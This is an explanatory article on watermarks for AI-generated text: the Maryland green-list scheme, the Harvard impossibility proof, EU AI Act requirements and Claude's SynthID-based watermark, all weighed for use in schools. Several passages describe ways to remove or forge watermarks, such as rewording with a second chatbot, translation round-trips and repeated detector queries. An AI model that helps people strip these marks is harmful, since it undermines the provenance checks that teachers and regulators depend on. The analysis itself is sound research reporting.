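An appendix to the paper equates 800 tokens with about 500 words, which would put a typical short essay at the point of detection. But it also equates 250 tokens with 200 words. At that ratio, a 500-word essay has 625 tokens, and the average score falls to about 3.8, below the threshold. If a typical reworder's expected score just reaches the threshold at 800 tokens, the test would catch about half of such essays at the first ratio and a third at the second.

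Even the 800-token figure is optimistic. The researchers pooled each student's answers, which were only 200 to 300 words long before rewording, so the 800 tokens came from several texts. They also used a stronger watermark, with δ = 4, and chose only answers that scored above 9 before rewording. With the more usual δ = 2, the green share where all continuations are equally likely is 71% instead of 95%. If rewording removed the same proportion of the excess green tokens, the test would need about 1,800 tokens, or roughly 1,100 to 1,500 words. A carefully reworded 500-word essay would usually escape detection. A teacher who tested a term's essays together would have a much better chance, provided the student had used the chatbot for most of them.

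*DUPE* (2024) tested student essays. When GPT-3.5 reworded machine-written essays, the green-list test and two commercial detectors missed significantly more of them. The study also reported a high false-positive rate for the watermark, which is hard to reconcile with theory or with the much larger test by Fernandez and colleagues.

### The Harvard impossibility result

In November 2023 a team led from Harvard asked whether any watermark could withstand every attacker with limited computing power. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) call such a watermark *strong*. A *weak* one has to survive only certain changes, such as edits to a fixed fraction of the words. Their attacker, for example a student trying to plagiarise an essay, can use the watermarked chatbot and weaker models, but not an equally good unmarked model.

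The team proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a text is good, even if they can't write one that good. The second is that the prompt has many good answers, which the attacker can explore by making small changes. The attacker can then eventually reach an answer that is as good as the original but otherwise random. The detector is no more likely to flag that answer than a person's text, regardless of the watermark's design or how well the company guards its key.

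A defender can't easily get around the argument by rejecting the second assumption. If a prompt has only one good answer, the wording can't vary enough to carry a watermark, which is the low-entropy problem Goldstein had illustrated with "SpongeBob Square". An essay question has many good answers, so it leaves plenty of room for both the watermark and the attack. The first assumption becomes safer as models get better at judging text.

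Despite the theorem, the attack can still take a lot of computation. The team removed three watermarks, including the Maryland one, from the output of Llama 2, Meta's open model, and GPT-4 judged the loss of quality to be mild. They described the attack as a proof of concept that worked neither perfectly nor very efficiently.

By 2025 watermarks had become much easier to remove. According to MBZUAI's *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models*, researchers at the Abu Dhabi university evaded every watermark they tested, using only a few hours of computing and with a negligible effect on the text's quality. Their attacker knew the watermark's algorithm but not its secret key, and had no access to the company's model. Goldstein's group had assumed in 2023 that the attacker did not know the algorithm either. That is a poor assumption for any published method, so the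 2025 result is the better guide to what a commercial evasion service could do. It doesn't mean that a student rewording text by hand would do equally well.

### Forged watermarks and accused students

An attacker can also put a model's watermark on text the model did not write, which researchers call *spoofing*. Sadasivan and colleagues learned enough about a secret-key watermark to help a person write text that passed as the model's. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so it almost always ranked the forged human text as more machine-like than real machine text. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported that a team at ETH Zürich succeeded in about 80% of its attempts to forge watermarks and 85% of its attempts to remove them. Later that year, Carnegie Mellon University's *Watermarked LLMs Offer Benefits but Leading Strategies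 Come With Tradeoffs* reported that researchers there had found vulnerabilities in every approach to watermark design.

Spoofing matters to an accused student because the p-value accounts only for high scores that occur by chance. Even a very small p-value doesn't rule out that someone who had learned the green lists made the text score high on purpose. A disciplinary panel would be wrong to read the p-value as the probability that the student is innocent.

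To frame a student this way, a forger would have to change the essay before the student submitted it, or submit another in the student's name, and a record of drafts might expose either. Sadasivan and colleagues were more worried about people forging offensive text to embarrass a chatbot's developer. But they also showed that a teacher could frame an innocent student under the rival database method, where their forgeries succeeded every time.

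### Goldstein on removal

In *A watermark for chatbots can expose text written by an AI*, Goldstein estimated that someone would have to change about half the words to evade detection. That is about right for a short passage. The typical 200-token text in his group's first experiments, with half the vocabulary green, had a z of 8.4. If changing half the words removed half the excess green tokens, z would fall to 4.2, just above the usual threshold. An 800-token text with the same proportion of changes would have a z of 8.4. Goldstein did not anticipate how easily a student could make these changes with a second chatbot.

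By October 2023 he was making more modest claims for watermarks. Feizi had just published a study of watermarks for AI-generated images and told Wired, "We broke all of them." In the same article (*Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, also available from TRAILS), Goldstein replied that "sophisticated actors" would always be able to evade detection, but "it's OK to have a system that can only detect some things." The reporter wrote that he saw watermarks as a form of harm reduction, useful against lower-level fakery.

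The text results support the harm-reduction argument, since watermark tests catch nearly all unedited text of reasonable length and almost never flag human writing. But people don't need to be sophisticated to escape detection. In Sadasivan and colleagues' experiment, the test missed nearly half the passages after an ordinary chat model rewrote them once. A platform fighting spam can still benefit from catching the rest. In a class, the test would mostly catch students who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged, and miss many who have a second chatbot reword it.

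Goldstein and his coauthors were doubtful about classroom use. In the ethics statement of their June 2023 paper, they wrote that a false accusation in the classroom is serious, while catching machine-written work has "only minuscule benefits to the learning experience of students".

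## 2023 to 2026: whether vendors will watermark and whether law should make them

A school can test for a watermark only if the company that runs the chatbot has added one, and Goldstein has said little in public about how to get companies to do this. The 2023 University of Maryland article paraphrases his view that watermarking could succeed in practice only if developers such as OpenAI cooperated on a standard implementation. According to TWIML AI's summary of a March 2023 podcast interview, he discussed ways of deploying a watermark and the political and economic incentives around adoption, but the summary doesn't include his opinions on them.

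Goldstein does not appear to have taken a public position on whether the law should require watermarks. His remark that vendors must cooperate could support either a legal mandate or a voluntary industry standard. His later work on watermarks has been technical. He and Furong Huang led an international competition in removing watermarks from AI-generated images, according to TRAILS's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks*.

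### Musser's and Ng's objections

Micah Musser, a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted in February 2023 that the Maryland watermark would work as intended. He thought a bad actor would look for a version of the generator without one. Musser had contributed to a study of AI-written propaganda, and his objection is strongest for propagandists, who have the motive and the skill to run their own models. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that this kind of watermark is applied while a model is running and needs no retraining. Anyone who downloads an open model can therefore leave the watermark out.

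Students can download open models too, as Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in Axios' *Teachers still can't trust AI text checkers*. He called watermarking an "excellent idea" but insufficient against plagiarism, because it needs widespread adoption by AI companies. Scott Aaronson, who had worked on watermarking at OpenAI, was less worried about determined students. "Most academic cheaters are pretty low effort," he said in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), "otherwise they'd do the work." He is probably right that few students will install an open model to write an essay. But having a second chatbot reword the first one's answer takes very little effort and often defeats a watermark.

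Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepted that watermarks could work technically but doubted that companies would use them. In The Batch's *Watermarking is a No-Go*, he argued that a vendor who watermarks alone risks losing customers to rivals, even if watermarking would make society better off. Students cheating on homework want text that teachers can't identify as AI-generated, and marketers want text that search engines can't identify, because they fear it would rank lower. Ng thought a national law would not solve this, because providers in other countries would have an incentive to ignore it. A monopolist could watermark without losing customers to rivals, but he did not want a monopoly. He expected some companies to talk about developing watermarks without ever releasing them.

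### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI developed a text watermark but held it back. Willison (2024), in *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the company's internal documents. In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. But in a survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% believed cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

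The 30% figure supports Ng's argument, although people don't always do what they say in a survey. It also supports Goldstein's point about cooperation. The users were asked about a case where only ChatGPT had a watermark, so their answers don't show how many would leave if every major chatbot had one.

The 69% figure is harder to interpret because the question was about cheating detection in general, and schools in April 2023 were using after-the-fact detectors. The measured error rates of those detectors are hundreds of times higher than the theoretical rate for a watermark test, so users had good reason to fear the detectors but much less reason to fear chance errors from a watermark. They could still worry that a teacher would treat permitted chatbot help as cheating, which a more accurate test would not prevent.

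An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the watermark was "technically promising" but had "important risks" that the company was weighing while it researched alternatives. Aaronson gave the commercial explanation, saying, "Every company is leery of doing this unilaterally." Willison concluded that a watermark was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage as long as students could choose among several capable models without one.

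Google is the main exception to Ng's forecast. It has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, before any European deadline required it to. Anthropic later adapted Google's method, SynthID-Text, for Claude.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires all companies that offer generative AI in the EU market to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a way that software can read. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*.

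The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which six independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June. Signing is voluntary, but companies have to comply with Article 50 either way. According to the code, enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to its commitments. Garina expects that non-signatories will have to prove compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny.

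For most content the code calls for several layers of marking, such as a watermark plus signed metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. According to the law firm Freshfields, providers must apply one to free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the code states text watermarks may be less reliable. In *Signed by the Machine*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, Forrest and Caravello put the threshold at about 150 words and say that, according to the code, it will probably fall as the technology improves. An ordinary essay is well above this length, but many short homework answers are below it.

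Under a separate rule, people and organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control. A student who hands an essay to a teacher isn't publishing it in this sense, so it seems schools still decide what students must disclose.

Ng's objection about borders has proved only partly right. Garina reports that the Commission's draft guidelines apply to providers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. Forrest and Caravello report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the code. But the law has little power over a provider with no European business, and even less over someone running an open model at home. The United States has no equivalent national rule for text, and California's AI Transparency Act covers only images, video and audio.

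### The watermark in Claude

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said in *How Claude’s text watermark works* that future Claude models would watermark their text and that it would add watermarks to older models over the following months. It said it was doing this to comply with the AI Act. The watermark carries no information about the user. It applies worldwide because Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a "durable way to scope it by region".

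Raschka wondered why Anthropic couldn't switch the watermark on only for European users. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, also had trouble believing the company, since websites often restrict features by country. But a reader pointed Raschka to Article 2 of the Act, which can cover a provider because of where people use its output. A provider can't tell from a user's location where the text will end up, so a regional switch might not satisfy the law. Anthropic says it is still evaluating other approaches, so the worldwide watermark may not be permanent.

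Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. In the simplest form of Google's method, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities instead of one. It then uses a secret key and the few preceding tokens to compute a pseudo-random score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. It keeps the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random. The full method runs many such rounds as a knockout tournament.

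Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely under the model, and only "grey" scores 1. The program will choose "grey" unless both draws produce "overcast", so the chance of "grey" rises from 50% to 75%. In another context the scores may be reversed. Someone with the key can recalculate the scores throughout a text and check whether high-scoring tokens appear more often than they would without a watermark. If one token is almost certain, both candidates will nearly always be the same, so choosing between them adds almost no watermark signal.

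This design avoids a drawback of the green list. If one token has a probability of 90% and its only alternative has 10%, SynthID-Text still chooses the first token 90% of the time, averaged over all possible scores. Under the green list with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, the average falls to about 83%, because boosting an unlikely token changes its probability far more than boosting a likely one. Anthropic traces SynthID-Text's approach to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Claude's watermark therefore serves the purpose Goldstein proposed but uses a competing method.

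The evidence suggests that watermarking does not noticeably reduce the quality of a model's answers. Google served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference either. Anthropic reports the same result from its internal tests.

It is less clear whether OpenAI watermarks text. Forrest and Caravello say it uses Google's technique on its images, but they don't mention a watermark in ChatGPT's text. By signing the code, OpenAI has committed to marking longer text as well.

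### A common standard and a public detector

Goldstein's condition in 2023 was that vendors cooperate on a standard implementation. European law has created a common duty to mark text, but the code deliberately doesn't prescribe a technique. Garina explains that no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements (effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability). Google and Anthropic use related methods with different keys. Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from another company's model, even if that text is watermarked.

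A school that wanted to check an essay against every major chatbot would therefore need a separate test for each vendor, and each test would add to the chance of a false positive. At the Maryland threshold of z = 4, five vendors' tests would together flag about 160 of every million honest essays, or 300 by the exact calculation. That is still far fewer than most after-the-fact detectors would flag. Arranging five kinds of access is probably the bigger obstacle.

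The difference is greater for the detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues allowed for either a public detector or a secret key, and Anthropic chose a secret key. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that need to check their own output can apply for access. In late November, Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test for the watermark.

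The restriction makes sense because anyone with unlimited access to a detector can keep rewording a text until it passes, and may learn enough to forge the mark. Aaronson suggested a compromise in which OpenAI would run a web page where people could paste in text and get an answer. This would keep the key secret, but a patient user could still test one rewording after another. The code requires providers to offer some means of detection, and Anthropic says its limited preview is consistent with its commitments.

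The restriction puts an accused student at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic's list of eligible groups doesn't include individuals, so the student would depend on the school, or on an outside researcher with access, to repeat the test.

### The criticism of 2026

In *Claude is marking its text*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) complained that users had not opted in to the watermark, couldn't see it and couldn't turn it off. Masnick cites a Business Insider report of users cancelling their subscriptions over it. He also notes that Google seemed to have been doing something similar with Gemini already. The contrast suggests that users reacted more to the publicity than to the watermark. A few cancellations don't show how many customers Anthropic lost. Unhappy users will also have fewer alternatives as rivals comply with the same law.

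Masnick worried about people who use AI in reasonable ways, such as getting comments on a draft, and who might face false accusations of "cheating". He had no sympathy for people who wanted to go on cheating. He argued that a watermark shows only whether someone used AI, without distinguishing between the many ways of using it. He also noted that the code doesn't require marks on text that a model has only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked, whereas Anthropic marks everything. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised a similar concern about press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate human drafts.

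A watermark can exist only in words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and the changes may be too few to detect. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, an article for IBM, rejected the idea that the watermark would be a "scarlet letter" on anyone who uses AI. He wrote that the degree to which it is present could help people infer whether Claude was involved and perhaps how much.

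It is difficult to establish from a watermark how much of a text a model wrote. In the Maryland group's news texts, about 80% of the watermarked tokens were green, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a similar test found 65% in an essay, the model might have written half of it, or all of it on a factual subject that left little choice of words. Anthropic says that the watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

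Translation is the hardest case for schools. Anthropic confirms that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. A student who drafts an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English may get as strong a result on a watermark test as one who wrote nothing. Such a test avoids the bias against the plain English of non-native writers, but they can still face accusations if they use Claude to translate their own work. Aaronson noted that a cheat, meanwhile, can ask a chatbot for an essay in French and then remove the watermark with a translation program.

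Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warned of the opposite error, false confidence in content marked as genuine. A teacher would make a similar mistake by treating a negative test as proof that a student wrote an essay unaided.

### What a school can check

Anthropic's list of watermarked models now goes back well before August 2026 and includes versions of Claude available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On some older models the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. For a school with access to the detector, Anthropic's description implies roughly these results:

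| What the student did | What Claude's detector would probably find |
|---|---|
| Pasted in a long answer from a supported Claude model | A watermark |
| Had Claude translate the student's own draft | A watermark |
| Had Claude correct only grammar and punctuation | Little or nothing |
| Pasted in a few sentences from Claude | Too little text for a reliable result |
| Had a model without a watermark reword Claude's whole answer | Probably nothing |
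| Used another company's chatbot | Nothing, even if that chatbot has its own watermark |

The school would also need to know what the detector's output means. Anthropic says that someone with the key can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude". This probability differs from the p-value in Goldstein's 2023 thread because it depends on what share of the essays Claude wrote. Suppose a test catches 90% of Claude's essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If Claude wrote one essay in ten, a flagged essay has a 91% chance of being Claude's. If Claude wrote one in a hundred, the chance is 48%. A much lower false-positive rate would shrink this gap, so a school should ask for that rate before it uses a result against a student.
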